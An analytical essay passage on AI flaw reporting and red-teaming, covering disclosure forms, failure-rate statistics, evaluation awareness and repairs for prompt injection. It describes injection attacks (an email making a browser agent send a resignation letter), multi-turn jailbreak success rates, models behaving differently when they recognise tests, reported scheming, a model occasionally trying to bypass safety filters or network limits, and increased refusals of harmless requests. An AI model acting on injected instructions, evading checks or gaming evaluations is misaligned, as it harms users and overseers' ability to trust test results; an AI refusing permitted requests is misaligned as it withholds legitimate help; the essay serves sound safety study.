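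Under this scheme, the same output can be a flaw in one model and acceptable in another. Meta published an extensive card for Llama 2, while Mistral released a base model for others to build on, with a card that Cattell and colleagues consider too sparse for their process. The scheme creates a bad incentive, since a vendor that promises little will have few flaws. To fix this, Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once enough people have adopted it, whatever the vendor intended. But they leave the threshold blank, and they assume vendors will want to take part because it helps them learn about problems early.

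It is debatable whether this is a separate institution. Cattell and colleagues, who come from security and privacy, call it an adaptation of coordinated disclosure. They also point out that the CVE programme and the bug bounty companies already have ways to settle disputes. But the subject of the disputes would be new. A panel that judges whether a vendor's claims about its product are true works more like an advertising regulator than like CERT/CC. In Abbott's terms, finders would need statistics to make a diagnosis, and the panel would make the final ruling on it.

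Cattell and colleagues planned a trial at DEF CON in 2024, and CSET (2024) reported on the event. The year before, contestants had looked for single prompts that made any of several models misbehave. In 2024 they all tested one model, and had to show that its behaviour significantly violated its model card and that their inputs were statistically likely to produce the bad output. Judges worked all weekend to assess each report by hand. According to CSET, deciding what counts as a failure or a harm is in many cases still "deeply subjective". For example, one kind of bad output was agreement with blatantly bigoted statements, and no one writing a model card can settle in advance which statements are blatant.

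### One form for every kind of flaw

In 2026, people who found AI flaws still had trouble working out where to report them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and drew on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Google distinguished four categories of prompt attack but accepted only three in its vulnerability programme, and it sent reports of forbidden content elsewhere. A jailbreak that worked on several companies' models had to be reported to each company separately, because the companies showed little sign of sharing reports.

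They propose a single form for every kind of flaw. The person reporting the flaw states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A report about curl would not need that last item. Merely possessing the evidence may be a crime, so the form does not accept reports involving this material and directs the person to the proper authorities.

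Longpre and colleagues are trying to connect existing institutions without replacing them. Two of them work at CERT, and their form can send one report to developers, security coordinators and AI incident databases at once. Their definition of a flaw follows CERT/CC's wording but extends it from security policies to policies on safety or other undesirable effects. Majumdar and colleagues also borrow from security. They propose centres that would route reports by subscription, so that Meta, for instance, would receive every report tagged with the name of one of its models. Longpre and colleagues call AI flaw reporting "decades behind" its software equivalent, which suggests that they expect it to develop in a similar way. They have tried the form with researchers who had real flaws to report, but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

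Companies' policies don't reveal much about which view they hold. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors, found that only 18 per cent explicitly addressed AI security in their disclosure documents. The rest may have neglected the matter or may believe their ordinary security policy covers it. The study allows for both explanations and leaves open whether AI vulnerabilities are distinct.

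Longpre and colleagues admit that a better form can't settle what people should report, because that decision "involves normative choices about acceptable AI behavior". Others may dispute the choices built into the paper's categories.

### Who decides what counts as harm

A security tester who gets into a hospital's patient records has found a breach, because the hospital has already decided who may read them. The tester doesn't have to ask whether that policy is a good one. To test an AI model for bias, persuasion or distress to users, somebody must first decide what behavior is acceptable. A chatbot that talks a smoker into quitting may use the same skill to talk a voter into changing sides, and a blunt answer about a diagnosis may distress one patient but be what another wanted.

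Singh and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers of several races. Most people attributed this to a mitigation that secretly added words about diversity to users' prompts, so that pictures of chief executives, for example, would not show only white men. Google agreed that the soldiers were a mistake, but people disagreed about the mitigation itself. Some thought models should not repeat the biases of the past, while others considered the correction "woke" or ahistorical.

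Microsoft and its critics also disagreed in 1997 over whether pwdump revealed a flaw in Windows. But neither side wanted strangers to copy people's passwords, so evidence of break-ins could narrow their disagreement. No number of extra pictures would have settled how a model should portray chief executives. The patch for curl harmed only attackers, but Google's remedy for one group's complaint led another group to complain.

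Practitioners interviewed by Singh and colleagues shared this uncertainty. One, whom they call Pravin, spoke of "uncertainty with what we desire to begin with". Another, Emily, helped organise a public competition because she thought a broad range of people should keep defining safety. In practice the developer has usually decided what counts as safe, or has left that to the testers. In 2022, for example, Anthropic asked paid crowdworkers to attack its model and judge for themselves what was harmful. Public events bring in more people, but Singh and colleagues point out that these people can only evaluate systems that companies have already built and have no direct say in those still under development.

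Some security specialists would rather not test AI models for fairness and ethics. A practitioner called Gavin told the researchers that people in security get "salty" about colleagues who do, and say "that's not really red-teaming". If many security specialists feel this way, the field may decline part of the jurisdiction that Sinha and colleagues claim for it.

The interviews are better evidence that practitioners disagree than of how the public would settle the matter. Singh and colleagues disclose that they work on preventing harms such as stereotyping and toxic language, and that one of their two organisations helped to host the 2023 DEF CON event. They don't want to end the disagreement with a fixed standard, because they fear that a checklist would weaken the critical thinking that makes red-teaming useful. Leaving the definition open may be good for the testing, but it makes a profession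 harder to build, because it is hard to certify people in finding failures while the field keeps debating what counts as one.

The argument from values doesn't apply to every AI model failure. Hardly anyone would defend a chatbot that gives away a stranger's card number or an assistant that forwards an inbox to a thief. Even for bias, a tester can check a model against a rule once someone has written it. Feffer and colleagues list the threshold of acceptable risk among the things to settle before red-teaming starts. A red team can ask what the threshold is, but experience in breaking into networks or training models gives its members no special authority to set it.

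## Failures that appear only some of the time

Once somebody has decided how much failure is acceptable, a tester has to find out whether a model stays within that limit. A tester could check for the curl flaw with one long hostname and one slow proxy, but learns much less about a model from a single try. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne told CSO Online that the same attack might work once, ten times or ninety times in a hundred tries. Testers therefore have to find out whether a failure exists, how often it occurs and under what conditions.

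### Why the same input gives different outputs

Some of the variation comes from the random choice of tokens. An early choice can affect everything after it. For example, a reply that opens with "Sure" is less likely to end in a refusal than one that opens with "Sorry". A tester can remove most of this variation by having the software always choose the most likely token. But most users don't have that setting, and a test that uses it will miss any failure that depends on a less likely token.

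The context varies too. Along with the user's message, a model reads the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents or web pages it has opened. Changing these can change the failure rate a great deal. In Anthropic's prompt injection tests of Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded when the model worked in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded when it operated a computer through the screen without extra safeguards. A failure rate therefore means little unless the setting is also given.

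Developers also update models and filters without notice, as cloud companies do with their services. If an attack stops working, the finder can't tell whether the developer fixed the flaw, changed something unrelated, or changed nothing and the last few attempts failed by chance.

When a failure appears only some of the time, honest people can disagree about a report of it. Suppose an input causes a failure 1 per cent of the time, and the developer's staff try it ten times. There is about a 90 per cent chance that they won't see the failure in any of those tries, and they may well close the report as impossible to reproduce. To prevent this, the finder has to send the model version, the settings, the whole context, and the number of tries and failures. In its survey of 23 red-teaming tools, CSET describes full logs of prompts and replies as the most thorough record, because a success rate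 alone does not show how much the individual replies varied.

The count of failures may be wrong. More than half of the testing tools in the survey can use another AI model to judge which replies are failures, and CSET found nothing in their documentation about how reliable those judgments were. Small errors matter when failures are rare. If a model fails 1 per cent of the time and the judging model wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good replies, the measured failure rate will be about 2 per cent, and about half of the recorded failures will be the judging model's mistakes.

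### What repetition does to a small rate

Call the chance of a failure on one try p. The chance of getting through one try without a failure is 1 − p, and if the tries are independent, the chance of getting through k of them is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attack works 1 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. An attacker who can automate 100 attempts is therefore more likely than not to succeed with an attack that a tester might have dismissed as hardly ever working.

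The number of tries also grows without any attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5, reports that monitoring of internal use caught occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. The model made these attempts while trying to finish the user's task, and they occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. At a rate of exactly 0.01 per cent, a million completions would contain about a hundred such attempts, but a test of a thousand runs would show none 90 per cent of the time.

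Longer tasks give a model more chances to fail within a single run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long-running work whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and paused access to the model while it built new tests and monitoring.

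### How many tries it takes to be sure

If a model fails 1 per cent of the time, 300 independent trials will still produce no failures about 5 per cent of the time. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out rates above 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

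The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. By the same rule, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent. That limit assumes that the scenarios are a fair sample of the attacks the product will face, but attackers have no reason to restrict themselves to attacks like those tested.

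Checking a repair costs more. Suppose a developer wants to show that new training has cut a failure rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The usual approximation for the number of trials each version needs is:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 7.85 comes from accepting a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference that isn't there and a 20 per cent chance of missing one that is. The formula gives about 2,300 trials per version, with about 46 failures expected before the repair and 23 after it. With only 300 trials per version, the developer would expect six failures before and three after, and the repaired version could easily fail more often by chance.

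### One prompt that always works

Two models can have the same average failure rate and need quite different responses. On a test with a hundred prompts, one model might always fail on a single prompt and never on the rest, while another fails on each prompt 1 per cent of the time. Both fail on 1 per cent of tries overall.

Suppose one model always fails on one of a hundred prompts and never on the rest, while a second model fails 1 per cent of the time on every prompt. An attacker who picks a prompt at random and sends it a hundred times has a 1 per cent chance of making the first model fail and a 63 per cent chance with the second. But once someone posts the first model's bad prompt online, everybody can make that model fail at will. This failure is much like a software bug, because the finder can demonstrate it, and the developer can reproduce it and check whether the prompt still causes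 it. The second model has no prompt that reliably makes it fail, and blocking any one of the hundred removes only a hundredth of the problem.

Published results mostly fall between these extremes. The table compares success rates for prompt injection with the rates the formula gives if every attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed. The Opus 4.5 results, from late 2025, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models.

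| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10; 63% at 100 | 38% at 10; 99% at 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no extra safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | over 99.9% at 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, benchmark by Gray Swan (Schneier on Security) | 3.1% | 20.0% at 15 | 38% at 15 |

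In every row, repeated attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts, most likely because the targets vary. Some fail within a few attempts and others resist however many times the attacker tries, so the easy successes come early. But an attacker who studies each refusal and adjusts could make later attempts more likely to succeed than the first. A single-attempt success rate therefore doesn't reliably predict what a persistent attacker can do, and testers have to measure success at several numbers of attempts.

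The same figures show progress. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts only 2.0 per cent of the time, less often than attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on the first attempt. But the comparison comes from Anthropic's own system card, and buyers would have trouble making one themselves. A mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat found that Anthropic published attack success rates by number of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for resisting known attacks. Google and Meta did not show how the success rate rose with repeated attempts.

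### Tests that the model recognises

More trials help only if they resemble real use, and a model may respond differently when it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Some models reason in writing before they answer, and this text may include a remark that the situation looks like a test. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also look for signs of recognition that never appear in the text.

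In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published work on training models not to scheme (pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate). According to Longterm Wiki, a second-hand compilation, the training reduced scheming in OpenAI's o3 but raised its evaluation awareness from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent. The increase is small, but some of the reduction in scheming could have come from the model recognising more of the tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found that models' reasoning about grading and oversight could also increase during training meant only to make them more capable.

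*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the problem soon led an outside evaluator to decline to judge a leading model's alignment, roughly whether it behaves as its developer intends, because the model's output too often included statements that it was in a test. According to Longterm Wiki, the evaluator was Apollo and the model was Claude Opus 4.6.

A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for measuring this awareness, points out that a model may behave worse in a simulation because its actions there have no consequences.

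Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the less expected pattern, in which six OpenAI models respected warnings less often in a safety test than in similar situations from real use of Codex, the company's coding tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the difference ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and the models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases, against 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in real use.

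The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. Models respected warnings 61.3 per cent of the time when their reasoning correctly identified this as the aim, but 22.8 per cent of the time when it named resistance to prompt injection instead, perhaps because a warning that looks like a planted instruction is something to ignore. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were in an evaluation, the results did not change significantly, but telling them the right or wrong aim moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

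Other results are as expected. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) put two Anthropic models in an environment that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but cut Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

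Anthropic had tried a more direct method on Opus 4.6, suppressing the internal signs of evaluation awareness. It reports modest increases in some bad behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, in a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6* by the blogger thezvi. Its ordinary tests could therefore have made the model look safer than it is. But Anthropic also suggests that the model may recognise misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same in real use.

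These findings make it hard to correct a result for evaluation awareness, because a tester doesn't know in advance which way the correction should go. Evaluation awareness can still make a good result much weaker evidence. Suppose a model passes all 300 trials but recognises 240 of them as tests and behaves well in those solely for that reason. Only the other 60 are evidence about real use, and they can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 5 per cent. Running the same 300 trials again wouldn't help, and if the model never mentions the test in writing, the tester may not know which 60 to count.

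cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, shows how much a published figure can leave open. Anthropic reported that in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signs of test awareness shaped a substantive choice, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5. According to cheema, the company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

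Comparing test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is the most convincing check so far, but it requires logs that outsiders rarely have. It also has to be repeated for new models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that a test may look realistic to one generation of models but artificial to the next.

### Chance in ordinary software

Security people have also dealt with chance for decades. A race condition is a flaw that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, and an attacker may repeat them thousands of times before the timing is right. The curl bug also depended on timing, because the proxy had to answer late. In fuzzing, testers feed a program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and wait for a crash, knowing that a run without one proves little. A side channel is an indirect clue to a secret, such as how long a computation takes. One measurement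 is usually too noisy to reveal anything, so attackers combine many.

Sinha and colleagues build on this experience. They want red teams to plan for varying behaviour by randomising tests, changing conditions and searching systematically for rare failures. The repeated-attempt formula would be familiar to someone who had spent years fuzzing browsers.

Intermittent software bugs differ from intermittent model failures in what happens after someone finds them. A fuzzer can save the input that caused a crash, and the programmer can often replay it to find the faulty line. Someone investigating a race condition can add a lock that forces the operations into a safe order, then reason from the code that the bad order can no longer occur. Chance made the bug hard to find, but the developer seldom has to show that it now occurs 1 per cent of the time instead of 2. A model usually has no faulty line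 to find, and the evidence for a repair is a change in how often the failure occurs.

Some conventional software also behaves differently under test. Malware often checks whether it is running on an analyst's machine and hides its malicious behaviour if it is, and in 2015 US regulators accused Volkswagen of selling cars whose software recognised emissions tests. Investigators could look for those checks in the code because somebody had written them, but no programmer wrote a test detector for Opus 4.6. A security background helps here mainly by making people suspicious of good results, but they will need different methods to investigate them.

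### What testers would need to know

The statistical part of this difference is one of degree. It calls for a better form of report and some statistical training, which many security testers can add to what they know. Raysatiro could describe the curl flaw by listing the conditions under which it occurred. For a model, a tester might report that a named version failed in seven of 400 tries in a stated setting. If the tries were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true failure rate is roughly 0.7 to 3.6 per cent. The tester should also say how they chose the prompts, who or what judged the replies, how often that judge was wrong, and whether they decided on 400 tries beforehand or stopped when the result looked good.

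Software can do most of this arithmetic, so knowing how to do it gives an occupation only a weak claim to jurisdiction. Skill in test design gives it a stronger one. Someone has to decide which prompts represent real use, whether repeated attempts are independent, and whether the model is responding to the task or to signs of a test. These decisions are matters of inference, and they resemble an experimental psychologist's work at least as much as a penetration tester's. A psychologist's subjects may also guess what the experiment is about.

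## Whether a model failure can be patched

Curl's developers changed some code, and the bug disappeared from every machine that ran the new version. After a tester shows that a model fails in seven of 400 tries, the model's developer can choose among several kinds of repair, which differ in speed, cost and what else they can break.

### Five kinds of repair

Retraining changes the model's parameters. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a round of retraining for Atlas, a browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for its user. OpenAI trained a second language model to write prompt injections against the agent. One was an email with instructions to send the chief executive a resignation letter. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI then trained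 the agent against the attacks that still worked and gave the new version to all Atlas users.

The last step was easier than for curl, because OpenAI runs the model on its own servers and can replace it for everyone at once (developers lose this advantage with open-weight models, which other people have already copied). But the training itself can be expensive, and nobody can confine its effects to one failure. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. Sonnet 5 did better on most measures of alignment and slightly worse on a few, including resistance to harmful standing instructions. Other changes between the two generations may explain part of the difference. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 kept a high rate of safe responses to harmful requests while refusing harmless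 ones about as rarely as any recent model. Developers can therefore sometimes improve a model's handling of both kinds of request, but they have to measure both to know whether they have.

Filters inspect a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model itself. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, uses classifiers that scan web pages and other untrusted material for hidden instructions and adjust the model's behaviour when they find any. In late 2025 Anthropic tested the extension against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

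| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards reduced successful attacks only slightly, and for Opus 4.5 hardly at all. The improved safeguards helped more than a better model did, since Sonnet 4 with the new safeguards resisted attacks far better than Opus 4.5 with the old ones. Still, Anthropic called a success rate of 1 per cent a "meaningful risk". Safeguards also helped much less when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through the screen, where they reduced an attacker's chance of success within 200 attempts only from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent, according to VentureBeat.

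A developer can update a filter without retraining the model, but the filter costs money to run. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* explains that a small filter model may miss an instruction inside a puzzle or a role-play that the larger main model can decode. A filter as capable as the main model would catch more but would make every request slower and more expensive.

Changing the model's instructions is the quickest repair, because it only requires editing text. However, the model receives those instructions in the same stream of text as the attacker's. Before introducing its browser extension, Anthropic rewrote the instructions on sensitive data and actions and blocked some categories of website. The first safeguards together cut the success rate of attacks from 23.6 to 11.2 per cent, but Anthropic reported only the combined effect, so outsiders can't tell how much the new wording contributed.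 Anthropic also found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in the company's own app, which adds safety instructions, than when testers used the model directly without any. A deployer that builds on the bare model therefore has to write its own safety instructions.

Limits on access restrict what a model can reach or who can use it. Anthropic blocked its agent from some websites, including financial services, so an attacker could no longer use it to get into someone's bank account, but customers could not use it to pay a bill either. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts unless a task requires them. Anthropic also limited who could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws, at first giving it only to selected partners. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), the company said in May 2026 that nobody, itself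 included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models. Restricting access protects people while better safeguards are missing, but it also keeps the tool from defenders who were not selected.

Redesigning the product is usually the slowest repair, because the deployer has to rebuild what surrounds the model. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, recommends a principle he found in an online discussion, that a model reading material from someone should have only that person's privileges. Under this principle, an assistant reading a stranger's email can't forward the inbox, whatever the email contains, because ordinary software refuses the request. But The Record notes that the principle's author thought it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Much of an assistant's value comes from acting on strangers' emails.

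A less drastic rule starts from the "lethal trifecta", the developer Simon Willison's term for access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. Meta's version lets an agent have at most two of the three in a session unless a human approves its actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) reports that at a conference in June 2026, the security researcher Ariel Fogel called both ideas helpful but incomplete. Researchers had already shown attacks that needed only two of the three. Lists of approved commands had sometimes helped attackers, because the commands they needed were already on the list.

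### Failures that outlast their repairs

All five repairs mitigate the model's failure rather than patch it, although a redesign can remove a particular route to harm. The lack of a patch matters more because some kinds of failure have lasted a long time.

In March 2020 CERT/CC published a vulnerability note about gradient descent, the method developers use to train most neural networks. It adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, each of which slightly reduces the model's error. The note covers classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. For a picture *x*, an attacker can find an adversarial example, *x′*, that differs from *x* by less than any small amount they choose but gets a quite different label. In known cases the search took between a few seconds and a few weeks on ordinary computers. Researchers had made a Tesla change lanes on a closed course by putting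 stickers on the road.

CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, which includes such altered inputs in the training data, and defence in depth, which surrounds the model with other protections so that one failure isn't enough to cause harm. It added that adversarial training makes attacks much harder but offers no guarantee. Sinha and colleagues, one of whom had helped write the note, reported in 2025 that more than a decade of research on altered images had brought little progress.

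Prompt injection raised the same concern about language models. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned security people against comparing it to SQL injection, a flaw they know well. Many websites store their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a site pastes whatever a visitor types into such a command, the visitor can type a command of their own and perhaps copy the whole database. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare, because programmers learned to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

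Programmers can't enforce such a separation in a language model. Training it to favour its user's instructions, or marking which text is data, makes an attack less likely to work but doesn't create a firm boundary. David C therefore thought that prompt injection might never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection had been. He advised organisations that couldn't tolerate the remaining risk to consider whether to use a language model at all.

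Two weeks later OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The admission is more credible because OpenAI sells a browser agent and has a reason to claim the opposite, although low expectations also help a company that may have to explain the next incident. In June 2026 OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security flaws, still attributed the problem to the way language models read text, according to Tech Times' *AI Agent Security Hits Its Reckoning* (2026).

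Newer results are better, but unevenly. Schneier on Security reports that on Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rate of attacks within 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent against Opus 5, down from 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was barely lower than the 20.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The most resistant model not made by Anthropic was Muse Spark, at 16.5 per cent. According to a second-hand account, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol robustness scores in October 2026 of 99.99 per cent against direct attacks and 97.13 per cent against attacks in outside material. Companies can clearly make prompt injection rarer, but nobody has yet shown the kind of separation of instructions from data that ended most SQL injection.

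SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that Cisco tested 15 models without additional safeguards and found that the length of a conversation greatly affected whether attacks succeeded. Some of the tests tried to elicit hate speech, which would count as jailbreaking here. Single-message attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 2.7 per cent of cases and multi-message attacks in 24.7 per cent, compared with 3.6 and 16.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A developer who trains a model until single-message attacks fail may therefore have fixed much less than the test suggests. Changing a setting can also matter as much as changing the model. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut the success rate of multi-message attacks from 88.3 to 43.5 per cent.

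### What a proof can rule out

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that for some rules no filter on a model's outputs can be perfect, so the field's youth may not be the only reason these failures last. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden texts and a guard as a program that blocks or passes each output. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. They assume that the model could produce any finite text, given the right prompt and random choices. Under this assumption, a perfect guard exists if and only if an algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it.

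Anyone who has the algorithm can use it as the guard. The converse also holds. Suppose someone has a perfect guard and wants to know whether a certain text is forbidden. They can run the model on each combination of prompt and random choices in turn until it produces that text, which must happen eventually, and then check the guard's verdict. This procedure is an algorithm for deciding whether a text is forbidden, so if no such algorithm can exist, neither can a perfect guard.

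A guard can enforce a list of banned phrases without error, but not a policy against harmful programs. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever stop running (Alan Turing's halting problem), and for the same reason no algorithm can tell from the text of every program whether running it would ever do a particular kind of harm. Every guard therefore makes infinitely many mistakes under such a policy, and a guard that lets no harmful program through must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

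This is less alarming in practice because the mistakes could all concern texts that nobody will ever ask for. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum error rate in ordinary use. The assumption about finite texts also fails if a product caps the length of its answers, since the number of possible outputs is then finite. A perfect guard would then exist in principle, although it might have to be an impossibly long list. A perfectly enforced policy can still be a bad one. For example, a filter that catches every output containing a certain card number will still pass the poem that spells out the digits in word counts.

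The theorem is most useful for deciding where to put a control. A program that can check and block each action before an agent takes it can perfectly enforce a ban on named actions, such as sending money, because it doesn't have to predict what a piece of text will lead to. This is a mathematical argument for David C's advice to limit what an agent can do instead of relying on catching every bad instruction.

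Apostol Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the stronger claim that for any finite set of guardrails there is a prompt that will make a model disregard them, as reported in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026). His argument in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but it doesn't seem to establish this. Vassilev shows that a statement about how long a program must be to output a given prompt is unprovable, but a filter can block the prompt without determining that length. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop every attack, though it would make the product useless.

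### Spectre, internet routing and late patches

Sinha and colleagues reply that security has unpatchable flaws too. One is Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and starts on them early. If it guesses wrong, it discards the results, but the work leaves traces from which another program may be able to infer secrets. Manufacturers can't simply remove the guessing, because much of a processor's speed depends on it. Another is in the Border Gateway Protocol, which the internet's networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. The protocol's original design has no check that this information is true, and too many networks now depend on it for anyone to replace it.

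The industry patches the attacks it knows about, adds safeguards that make new ones harder, and relies on defence in depth for the rest. OpenAI plans to do much the same for Atlas. Security also has impossibility results. Amer and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can decide whether a program is a virus, but companies still sell antivirus software.

The reply also has a practical side, since many flaws that could be patched are not. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used Mythos to find flaws in open-source software and report them to the volunteers and companies that maintain it. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes the security company Tuskira's analysis of the first 1,596 reports. Maintainers typically acknowledged a report within hours, but only about 6 per cent of the flaws had a patch at the time of the count.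 Tuskira estimated that it takes three to five months after the private report for a fix to be running in a company's systems. Companies are slow partly because patches can break things too. A stricter check on input may reject data that used to work, so companies commonly spend two to six weeks testing an update to an ordinary package.

By November the backlog had grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Most of the findings had never reached a maintainer, so it is fairer to measure the fix rate against those that had. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported 4,866 flaws that maintainers had received but not visibly fixed, which puts the rate at about 4 per cent. The same calculation with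 VulnCheck's September figures, 202 fixed and 2,096 outstanding, gives about 9 per cent. The rate fell because Anthropic's reports to maintainers more than doubled in two months, while fixes rose by 15.

Some of the reports did not need a fix. Stenberg received 45 for curl, and 19 of the 34 he had analysed by early November were not vulnerabilities. The count also misses some repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's public ledger covers only open-source projects, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly patch in their own products. A well-staffed project can also fix flaws quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had helped it find in Firefox 150, according to Techzine.

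Delay in patching matters because, although few flaws are ever exploited, the patch often comes too late for those that are. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports, from VulnCheck's data, that of the flaws first exploited in the first half of 2026, about 23 per cent were attacked on or before the day they were disclosed, and half within 80 days.

Patching software is less tidy than the curl story suggests, but it still differs from fixing a model. Thousands of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger remain open because nobody has had time to write a few lines of code, and more staff would shorten the list. Hiring more programmers wouldn't get OpenAI a patch for prompt injection, because nobody knows what to write. Spectre and the flaws in internet routing are much closer parallels, and they show that security people can work on flaws they don't expect to remove. But such flaws are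 exceptions in software security, where most bugs can be removed, and they are normal for people who test models.

### Classes that stay open and instances that close

Sinha and colleagues suggest recording an unpatchable AI flaw as a class of weakness, and each specific attack that uses it as a separate vulnerability. Software security already makes this distinction. CVE assigns numbers to individual flaws, while the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues the kinds of mistake that cause them. The overflow in curl has a CVE number, and buffer overflows as a class have entries in CWE. The curl project could patch its own flaw, but nobody expects to eliminate buffer overflows altogether, because programmers will keep making that mistake.

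EchoLeak, a prompt injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot that could extract a user's data without any action by the user, was assigned CVE-2025-32711. That number identifies a specific product and a known route for extracting data. Microsoft can close that route even if prompt injection remains possible, and other companies can check whether their own assistants have a similar one. CERT/CC's 2020 note looks more like a record of a class of failures. It lists no vendor because it describes no particular product, and its severity score is zero, with all the scoring fields blank.

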